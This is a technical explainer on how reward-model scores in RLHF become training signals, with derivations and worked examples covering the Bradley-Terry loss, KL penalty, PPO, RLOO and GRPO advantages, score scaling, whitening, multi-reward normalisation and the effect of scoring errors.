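# Reward models as graders in RLHF: the scale and noise of the reward signal

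## How a reward model's score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of several texts is better. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a rule for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

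OpenAI developed the recipe for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to train a model with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a chosen style and summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the InstructGPT models, applied it to a wide range of user requests. Developers now combine RLHF with other stages of training, but the training signal from the reward model is still a single number for each response.

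A reward model's score goes through several steps of arithmetic before it changes the language model's weights, and the size of the score matters in most of them. But the score has no natural zero, and it contains errors. The following example takes one prompt through one training step to show where this could matter. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Four responses are sampled from the policy, and the reward model scores A at 1.3, B at 0.7, C at 0.5 and D at −0.1 (the numbers are invented).

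### What the reward model computes

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Normally, the last layer turns a hidden state, the vector of internal activations at one position in the text, into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). InstructGPT's developers took a model they had already trained on example answers and replaced that layer with a linear head, which outputs one number, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state.

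The head can produce a number at every token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, shows that the code feeds in the prompt and response together, obtains a value at each position and keeps only the last. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last value is therefore the only one based on the entire response.

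The training data are comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking people for absolute ratings, and found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which says that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

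Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each pair in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected).

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. This is about 0.05 for a pair the model ranks correctly with a gap of 3, and about 0.95 if it ranks the same pair the wrong way round by the same margin. Training therefore responds most to pairs whose labels the model gave a low probability, which include both the model's mistakes and labeling errors.

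Data collection varies. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and used the four-way version of the same loss. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled those pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they trained on all the pairs from each prompt together.

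The formula converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. In the example, A leads D by 1.4, which gives 80%, while B leads C by only 0.2, which gives 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. A single score can't be converted into a probability this way. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so preference data don't determine the zero point, and a different constant could be added for each prompt. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* loosely describes the output of an RLHF reward model as the probability that a text is of high quality, but its equations turn only score differences into probabilities.

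Reward scores are in units of log odds, so the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one text over the other, not necessarily how much better it is. The gap can be large when two answers differ only by a misplaced comma that everyone notices, and small when one answer contains a serious factual error that half the labellers miss.

### From one score to a reward on every token

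The reward model scores a whole response, but the policy produces the response one token at a time. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in all three OpenAI papers, treats every token as a separate action and needs a reward for each. The usual convention is to add the entire score to the last token's reward, so earlier tokens receive nothing from the reward model.

They do receive something else. To keep the policy from drifting too far, the algorithm compares it at each token with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reward for token t is

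r(t) = −β · [log π(t) − log π_ref(t)], with the score s added at the last token.

Here π(t) is the probability of token t under the policy, given everything before it, and π_ref(t) is its probability under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Added up over the response, the rewards come to

R = s − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt and y the response. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, which gives the KL penalty its name.

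A Hugging Face post works through an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response has three tokens: a comma, "he" and "would". After an update, the tokens' log-probabilities differ from those under the reference model by −0.3315, −0.0426 and +0.6351. With a reward model score of 0.4 and β = 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code for its style tasks, the three rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. (The post omits the penalty's minus sign; these figures restore it.) The first two tokens have become less likely than under the reference model, so each gets a small bonus. "Would" has become nearly twice as likely, so about 0.095 is subtracted from the score. The penalty can therefore raise the reward for a single token, although on average over the policy's responses it never does.

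*Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In every case, β sets how many points of score offset one unit of log-probability, so the same β restrains the policy less when the scores are more widely spread.

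### Policy gradient, baseline and advantage

The rewards now have to change the weights. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected reward fastest. For whole responses it is

gradient = average over sampled responses of R · ∇ log π(y|x).

The second factor is the change in weights that would most increase the log-probability of this response. The reward multiplies that change, so a large positive reward pushes strongly towards making the response more likely, and a negative reward pushes towards making it less likely.

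This is a poor estimator when it uses raw scores. Three of the four explanations of the blue sky have positive scores, so the update would raise the probabilities of A, B and C, even though C scores below the average of the four. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers that of others, so these errors cancel over very many samples, but not over four.

The remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline b, an estimate of the policy's expected reward on the prompt. This usually reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged if b does not depend on the sampled response. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses is the sum of π · ∇ log π, which equals the sum of ∇π, the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so this gradient is zero, and multiplying it by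 b adds nothing to the expected gradient.

The difference R − b is the advantage. Its sign determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that the true advantage, measured against the exact expected reward, gives almost the lowest possible variance. The exact expected reward is unknown, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

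### Three ways to get an advantage

PPO uses a critic, a second network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Write V(t) for the prediction just before token t. Schulman and colleagues start from the amount by which one token changes the outlook:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(t+1) − V(t).

They then add up the later changes with shrinking weights, a procedure known as generalised advantage estimation:

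A(t) = δ(t) + (γλ) · δ(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ(t+2) + …

The discount γ is normally 1 in RLHF, so λ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how strongly later changes in outlook affect the advantages of earlier tokens. In the three-token example, if the critic predicts 0.20 before the comma, 0.20 before "he" and 0.25 before "would", the changes in outlook are 0.050, 0.056 and 0.055. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are 0.153, 0.108 and 0.055.

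At λ = 1 the sum equals the total reward from token t onwards minus V(t), so the score enters every token's advantage in full. At λ = 0 the score directly affects only the last token's advantage, and all earlier tokens depend on the critic's predictions. At the usual λ = 0.95, the weight on the final surprise a hundred tokens before the end is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%, so in a long response the score reaches early tokens mainly through the critic's predictions.

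Researchers disagree about whether that is worth doing. Schulman and colleagues designed the method for simulated walking robots, which receive a reward at every moment, much of it due to actions other than the one being evaluated. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that language models are an easier case, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step and the gradient estimates vary less. When they ran PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the training reward fell steadily as λ decreased. Those runs used a single dataset and 7-billion-parameter models, and training reward measures how well the optimiser does, not how good the text is. Still, the results make it harder to justify the critic by variance reduction alone.

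The critic also takes up a lot of memory. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that with a 7-billion-parameter policy, each of the four models PPO keeps in memory (policy, critic, reference model and reward model) takes about 14 gigabytes. Starting the critic from the reward model's weights, as in InstructGPT, gives it sensible first predictions but doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

Ahmadian and colleagues drop the critic and treat the whole response as one action. Their method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which they took over from earlier work, samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the others as the baseline for each:

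A(i) = R(i) − [sum of R(j) over the other responses] / (k − 1).

Leaving out response i keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the one-line proof requires. R(i) is still the score minus the KL penalty, but the penalty is now computed over the whole response. Every token in a response has the same advantage.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, objects to the critic partly for its size and partly because a score that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO's advantage is

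A(i) = [s(i) − mean(s)] / std(s),

with mean and standard deviation taken over the group, which in the DeepSeekMath experiments had 64 members. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss as a term of its own, so the advantage contains nothing but scores. *DeepSeekMath* adds that comparison within a group suits a reward model whose training data were themselves comparisons between responses to one question. That holds for the subtraction, which removes whatever constant the preference data left open for the prompt. It is less obvious why it should hold for the division.

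### The four responses, worked through

Suppose the prompt about the sky comes up in the first update of a training run. The policy still equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero and each response's reward equals its score. The group mean is 0.6. The squared deviations from it are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Response | Score | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
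|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.37 | +0.93 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.57 | +0.13 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.83 | −0.93 | −1.4 |

Both methods make response C less likely even though its score is positive. With λ = 1, a critic that predicted exactly 0.6 for this prompt would give the first tokens of the four responses advantages of 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7.

These are the deviations from the mean, and the RLOO column is 4/3 times as large. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the general rule that, with J responses, the leave-one-out advantage is J/(J − 1) times the deviation from the full group mean. Including a response in its own baseline therefore does no harm beyond shrinking every advantage by the same proportion.

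GRPO's figures depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. The formula in Lambert's lecture divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, as the table does. The code beside it calls a library function that by default divides by one less than that number, which would give a standard deviation of 0.58 and advantages of 1.21 and 0.17. In a group of 64, the two versions differ by less than 1%.

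Within this one prompt, the two methods differ only in overall strength. Both push A seven times as hard as B, but each GRPO advantage is 1.5 times the RLOO one. That factor depends on the spread of the scores, so it varies from prompt to prompt. In a batch with several prompts, the methods therefore also differ in how much weight they give each prompt relative to the others.

One more operation stands between advantage and weights. PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, during which the policy moves away from the version that produced them. For each token, both algorithms form the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one and maximise

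min[ ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ].

With a typical ε of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. In the PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, this limit took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did not meaningfully change learning, so the advantage mostly reaches the weights unchanged. The original form of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a long response affects the update less than a token with the same advantage in a short one.

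### A learned grader in the place of an environment

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes from an environment, such as a game with a scoreboard or a simulation in which a robot moves forward or falls over. In RLHF, the reward model supplies the reward instead. The formulas stay the same, but the reward is now an estimate of what people would prefer, fitted to a limited set of comparisons.

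Each episode is also unusually short. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the setting as a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, takes in a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The reward model gives no score partway through, so a response with one excellent paragraph and one false one gets a single number, with no indication of which tokens were responsible for it.

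The reward model's weights are frozen during a round of training, so the same prompt and response always get the same score, and an error on a certain kind of text recurs each time the policy produces such text. Meanwhile, the policy's responses become less like those in the comparisons the reward model was trained on. To deal with this, Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh labels during training and refitted the reward model 19 times after its initial training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's texts. Refitting made no difference for the simpler style tasks. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar loop, in which the reward model trains further between rounds on the policy's latest responses mixed with 10% of older data.

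Some graders of 2025 and 2026 generate text, unlike a classic reward model, which outputs only a score. Lambert's 2026 book covers generative reward modelling, also known as LLM-as-a-judge, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to a prompt. The judge receives the prompt, the response and a set of instructions, then writes an assessment that ends with a mark. With a rubric, it assesses whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The mark goes into the same advantage formulas as any other score, but a gap of 1 on a 1 to 10 scale set by the instructions no longer corresponds to a 73% preference. If the assessment is sampled, the same response can get different marks on two runs. Coarse scales also produce ties. When all four explanations of the blue sky get a 7, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update beyond the KL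 penalty.

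## What changing the scale of the scores does: the derivations

Two reward models can rank the responses to every prompt in the same order and still train different policies, because the update uses the size of the scores as well as their order. In the simplest cases, one model's scores equal the other's plus a constant or times a positive factor. Each algorithm cancels some of these changes and lets others affect the policy, and the derivations below show which.

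### A free constant for every prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, and labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. Preference data therefore cannot distinguish a reward function from one that adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even if the constant differs between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

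A trained reward model's scores for each prompt sit around some level, but the loss doesn't tie that level to quality. A score of 5 on one prompt and −1 on another is no evidence that the policy did better on the first. This is a problem when an algorithm compares scores across prompts. For example, a batch might contain two responses to prompt A, scoring 5.2 and 5.0, and two to prompt B, scoring −1.1 and −1.5. The batch mean is 1.9, and the group means are 5.1 for A and −1.3 for B.

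| Response | Score | Score minus batch mean | Score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 5.2 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| A, second | 5.0 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| B, first | −1.1 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| B, second | −1.5 | −3.4 | −0.2 |

With the batch mean as the baseline, the update raises the probability of both responses to prompt A and lowers the probability of both responses to prompt B, including the better one. Subtracting each prompt's mean score instead removes the offsets.

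Subtracting the batch mean does harm by leaving noise in the updates. As with other baselines, the common push on the A responses averages out over enough samples, but two are too few. The common part of A's advantages is 3.2, 32 times the 0.1 that separates each response from the group mean. PPO's critic takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to subtract each prompt's offset. Until it does, PPO has the same problem.

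Some developers deliberately compare across prompts. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, normalise each reward by the running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all past rewards for users with similar tastes. If μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation within the group, their advantage splits into two parts:

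A = (σ_G / σ_p) · A_GRPO + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p.

The second part is the same for every response in the group, and it is positive when the group as a whole scores above the usual level for those users. That level is meaningful for their rewards because they measure whether an answer is correct or how closely a text matches a reference. With Bradley-Terry scores, the second part would also include the arbitrary offset.

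Even in their setting, it is unclear how much this part contributes. Their method correctly picked a user's next film from four candidates 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% for GRPO. Since μ_p works as an ordinary baseline, it can't change which responses the expected gradient favours. The gain more likely comes from dividing by the steadier σ_p, or from effects on noise and clipping.

### Scale and the KL penalty

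The KL penalty makes the scale of the scores matter even after infinitely many samples. For one prompt, RLHF maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is the average over the policy's responses and r is the reward before the penalty. If π may be any distribution over responses, the best one has a closed form. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

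β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

Adding a constant C(x) to every score for the prompt multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), and the two factors cancel. The free constant therefore has no effect on the optimal policy, which is the second lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Multiplying every score by c does have an effect, because

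exp(c · r/β) = exp(r / (β/c)).

Doubling the scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. If β is zero, the scale doesn't affect which policy is best, only the size of the steps towards it.

For any two responses, the optimum multiplies their odds under the reference model by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). In the blue-sky example with four explanations, A scored 1.4 above D, and B scored 0.2 above C. At β = 1, the odds of A against D rise by a factor of 4.1, which equals the reward model's predicted odds that people prefer A. At β = 0.15, the odds of A against D rise by a factor of about 11,300. The odds of B against C rise by a factor of 3.8, although people would choose B over C only 55% of the time. Doubling the scores at that β raises the factor for B against C to 14.

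Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two high-scoring responses, one that beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the scores differ by 2.3, and with β = 1 the optimum increases the second response's probability relative to the first tenfold. The reward model probably can't tell such responses apart reliably. To address this, they apply a sigmoid transform that flattens high scores. Adding a constant to all the scores would change the effect of a nonlinear transform, so they first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

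The scale of the scores, unlike the offset, depends on the preference data. When labellers agree more often, the reward model trained on their labels gives wider score gaps for the same pairs of responses. A β that worked with one reward model can therefore be too small or too large for another that ranks responses the same way.

### What whitening undoes in PPO

PPO programs often rescale numbers at several points between the score and the update. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, distinguish two operations on rewards. Reward normalisation subtracts the mean of the scores under the initial policy and divides by their standard deviation, using the same two values for the whole run. Reward whitening rescales all the token rewards in a batch, including the KL penalties, so that their standard deviation is 1. Many programs also whiten the advantages,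 subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation.

Advantage whitening comes last, so it determines which earlier changes still have an effect. Multiplying both the score s and β by c multiplies every token reward by c and, once the critic has learned the new scale, every advantage as well. The standard deviation of the advantages also grows by a factor of c, so whitening returns the same numbers as before.

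If someone multiplies only the score by c, the total reward becomes

c · s − β · k = c · [s − (β/c) · k],

where k is the log-ratio between policy and reference model, summed over the response. Whitening removes the c outside the brackets and leaves the β/c inside. It thus cancels the overall size of the rewards but not the balance between score and penalty.

Reward whitening scales the score and the penalty together, so whitening the advantages afterwards makes it mostly redundant, except for fluctuations between batches and its effect on the critic. Reward normalisation scales only the score. Dividing the scores by 4 and keeping β at 0.05 gives the same optimum as keeping the original scores and raising β to 0.2. Some programs adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, so a larger score scale leads to a larger β, which restores much of the original balance.

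Because the critic's loss is the squared error of its predictions, doubling all rewards quadruples it, and whitening the advantages doesn't prevent this. When a program adds the critic's loss to the policy's with a fixed weight, the critic's share of the total grows. Liu and colleagues had a related problem when they reused PPO's critic to guide a search for better text. After reward whitening, the critic's predictions contain a scaling factor that varies from batch to batch, so the search can't add them to raw rewards. For their experiments on sentiment and toxicity, they retrained the models without reward whitening or the adaptive β.

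Advantage whitening doesn't remove prompt offsets either, because it subtracts the same number from every advantage in the batch. In the example with prompts A and B, suppose an untrained critic predicts the same value for both. The standard deviation of the four advantages is 3.2, nearly all of it due to the offset between the prompts. After whitening, the advantages are 1.03, 0.97, −0.94 and −1.06, so those of the two responses to B differ by only 0.12. Subtracting the group means before whitening gives ±0.63 for A and ±1.26 for B, which increases the difference for B to 2.5, about twenty times as much.

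### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group instead of the batch. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by c, so the advantages don't depend on the overall scale of the reward model's scores. Since GRPO keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage, the same β works for a reward model with scores of any size.

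However, the divisor varies from prompt to prompt, so the strength of the penalty relative to the score varies too. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in large groups, dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation σ amounts to leaving the scores undivided and using a penalty coefficient of βσ. With β = 0.04, this effective coefficient is 0.02 when σ is 0.5 and 0.08 when σ is 2. As training concentrates the policy on a few responses, σ usually falls, which weakens the penalty.

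Their formulas for a question with only two possible answers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%, one answer scores 0.02 higher and β is 0.04. The ordinary RLHF optimum gives the better answer a probability of 62%. GRPO with large groups settles at more than 99.9%, and would do so for any gap above zero. GRPO's penalty also differs from the usual one, since its gradient matches that of a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. The analysis ignores clipping and assumes the policy can set the probabilities for each question freely, so a real language model may not reach these values.

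#### Which prompts gain weight

Division also changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. This is easiest to see with a checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a fraction p of the group passes, each pass lies 1 − p above the mean and each failure lies p below it. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The mean absolute advantage without division is

p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · p = 2p(1 − p),

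and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into 2√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | Mean absolute advantage without division | With division | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 3.3 times |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 times |

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the pattern in the last column, which they call a question-level difficulty bias because questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong gain the most weight. They note that reinforcement learning programs commonly normalise advantages, but usually over the entire batch, which does not change the questions' relative weights. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It also removes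 the averaging over each response's length.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) states the objection more strongly: very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the rare responses in a group, but the average size of the advantages across the group is smaller. If seven of eight responses pass, the single failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each pass has +0.38, so the average size is 0.66. If four pass and four fail, every response has +1 or −1, so the average size is 1.

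The two observations are compatible. Without division, a prompt with a 10% pass rate has 36% of the mean absolute advantage of a prompt with a 50% pass rate. With division, it has 60%. Division therefore increases the relative weight of the prompt with the 10% pass rate, but the prompt with the 50% pass rate still counts for more.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the same result for the update itself. In the average over the group, the passes have a total weight of p(1 − p)/σ, which equals σ, and the failures have −σ. The update for one prompt is therefore

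σ · (mean gradient of log π over the passes − mean gradient of log π over the failures).

Leaving out the division by σ replaces σ with σ². Both are largest for an even split and zero when all responses get the same mark, but σ² falls faster as the split becomes more uneven. The difference between the two mean gradients also varies from prompt to prompt, so σ alone doesn't determine the length of the update.

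Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores changes the objective as well as the step size. Without division, the expected update follows the gradient of the pass rate p, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt. With division and large groups, the expected update follows the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Raising a pass rate from 5% to 10% then counts nearly twice as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. This is a bias if the goal is the highest average pass rate, but a developer who cares most about problems the model can barely solve might want it.

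How much this matters depends on how difficult the prompts are. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates measured from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In the limit of large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total gradient size without division and 24.7% with it. In groups of eight, their share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups on these problems are unanimous, meaning that the responses are all correct or all incorrect. Division has no effect on a unanimous group, because every deviation is zero. For a problem with pass rate p, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. By this formula, 44% of the problems would yield no signal in groups of eight.

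They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with pass rates drawn from the same data. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. Each simulated prompt had its own single adjustable number, so the simulation left out how progress on one prompt can help or hurt another in a language model.

#### The same division with learned scores

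When marks are 0 or 1, a small standard deviation means that one outcome is rare, and such a lopsided group has a smaller mean absolute advantage. Learned scores can be close together without being lopsided, so a small standard deviation need not reduce their mean absolute advantage. Suppose four responses to another prompt score 0.13, 0.07, 0.05 and −0.01, a tenth of the scores for the blue-sky explanations. GRPO gives them the same advantages as the explanations, 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The two prompts count equally, although the scores for the second differ by only a tenth as much. If those small differences are mostly error, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the error too.

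In groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes everything but the order of the scores. If the scores differ by d, each lies |d|/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also |d|/2. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 whether d is 0.01 or 10. They are +0.71 and −0.71 if the program divides by one less than the group size when it computes the variance. As Vojnovic and Yun point out, the policy learns to win pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's confidence in each comparison no longer matters. People would split 55 to 45 between explanations B and C and 80 to 20 between A and D, but both pairs produce the same advantages. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of ±0.1 for the first pair and ±0.7 for the second.

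### Adding several scores

Developers often want several things from a response and add up separate scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Any constant in either score drops out with the group mean. The spread of each score does not. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of two scores within a group, and let A₁ and A₂ be the advantages GRPO would compute from each alone. If a program adds the scores first and normalises afterwards, the result is

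A = (σ₁ · A₁ + σ₂ · A₂) / σ_sum,

where σ_sum is the standard deviation of the summed scores. Each score has a hidden weight equal to its spread. With spreads of 2 and 0.5 and no correlation between the scores, A is 0.97 · A₁ + 0.24 · A₂, so the first score counts four times as much even if the developer meant them to count equally. Explicit weights w₁ and w₂ multiply the spreads, so a developer who doesn't know the spreads can't tell what the weights will do. Leaving out the division by σ_sum, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the same proportions within each prompt.

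The remedy is to normalise the scores separately before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, does this in a variant of GRPO. The method computes A₁ and A₂ separately within each group, adds them with weights the developer chooses, and then normalises the sums over the entire batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more scores. In the paper's experiments, training sometimes failed to converge without it.

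The paper's main argument for the method is that it preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria. GRPO gives them the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, whether the second response wins on both criteria or wins on one and ties on the other. Normalising each criterion's scores before adding them gives ±1.41 when it wins on both and ±0.71 when it wins on only one.

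In one of their experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to call software tools. The reward for correct format was 0 or 1, while the reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
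| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The hidden weights may explain why the format disappeared entirely without division. When all four responses in a group get the same correctness score, only the format reward varies. GRPO's division scales that small difference up to full size, so the model gets a strong training signal for the format from some prompts. Without division, the format advantages stay small next to the correctness advantages of other prompts in the batch. The runs don't test this explanation, and the paper attributes the failure to unstable training. Its argument about lost distinctions doesn't explain the result, since leaving out the division preserves slightly more distinctions than GRPO does.

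GDPO's advantage was less consistent in mathematics, where one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers. On the easier MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with GRPO, at 94.1% against 93.9%.

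Normalising each score puts the weights in common units, but it doesn't make the goals equally easy to reach. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, because staying within the limit was so much easier than solving the mathematics problems. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With that rule, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

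Normalising each score separately also reweights extreme prompts for each score individually. If 15 of 16 responses satisfy a format rule, the one that breaks it has a format advantage of −3.9, however minor the rule. That may be useful for a reliable check, but it is riskier for a learned score that is occasionally wrong. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses separate normalisation, with a weighted sum of the normalised advantages, to train a model that searches for information while it reasons.

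Giving the scores equal spreads doesn't settle which responses should get a high total either. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The two responses' raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, so a very high score on one property fully makes up for a poor score on the other.

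Subtracting the group mean can weaken a bonus or remove it altogether. Developers who want varied answers may add a bonus for each response that differs from the others in its group. In a group of two, the responses differ from each other by the same amount, so they get the same bonus, and subtracting the mean removes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that such a pairwise bonus keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged doesn't cover this case, because each response affects the others' rewards and therefore the baseline. For a plain bonus of this kind, tripling the coefficient restores the intended weight in groups of four, but no coefficient can restore it in groups of two.

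## What noise in the scores does to advantages: the derivations

Rescaling acts on everything in a score, including the reward model's errors. To follow the errors, write the score of response y to prompt x as

s(x, y) = v(x, y) + e(x, y),

where v is the response's true value in the units of the scores and e is the error. Training only ever sees the sum. An error that all responses to a prompt share works like the arbitrary offset and disappears with the group mean, so the errors that matter are those that differ between responses to the same prompt.

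### Noise and systematic error

The policy gradient averages the reward times ∇ log π, so it splits into two averages:

average of s · ∇ log π = average of v · ∇ log π + average of e · ∇ log π.

The first average is the update that perfect scores would give, and the second is what the errors add to it in expectation. Suppose a reward model overrates long responses by 0.01 points per token. The second average then equals 0.01 times the gradient of the policy's mean response length, so training makes responses longer whether or not this improves them. An extra 300 tokens adds 3 points to a response's score, enough to raise the predicted probability that it is preferred from 50% to 95%. Sampling more responses doesn't remove this systematic error, because it only estimates the same biased update more precisely.

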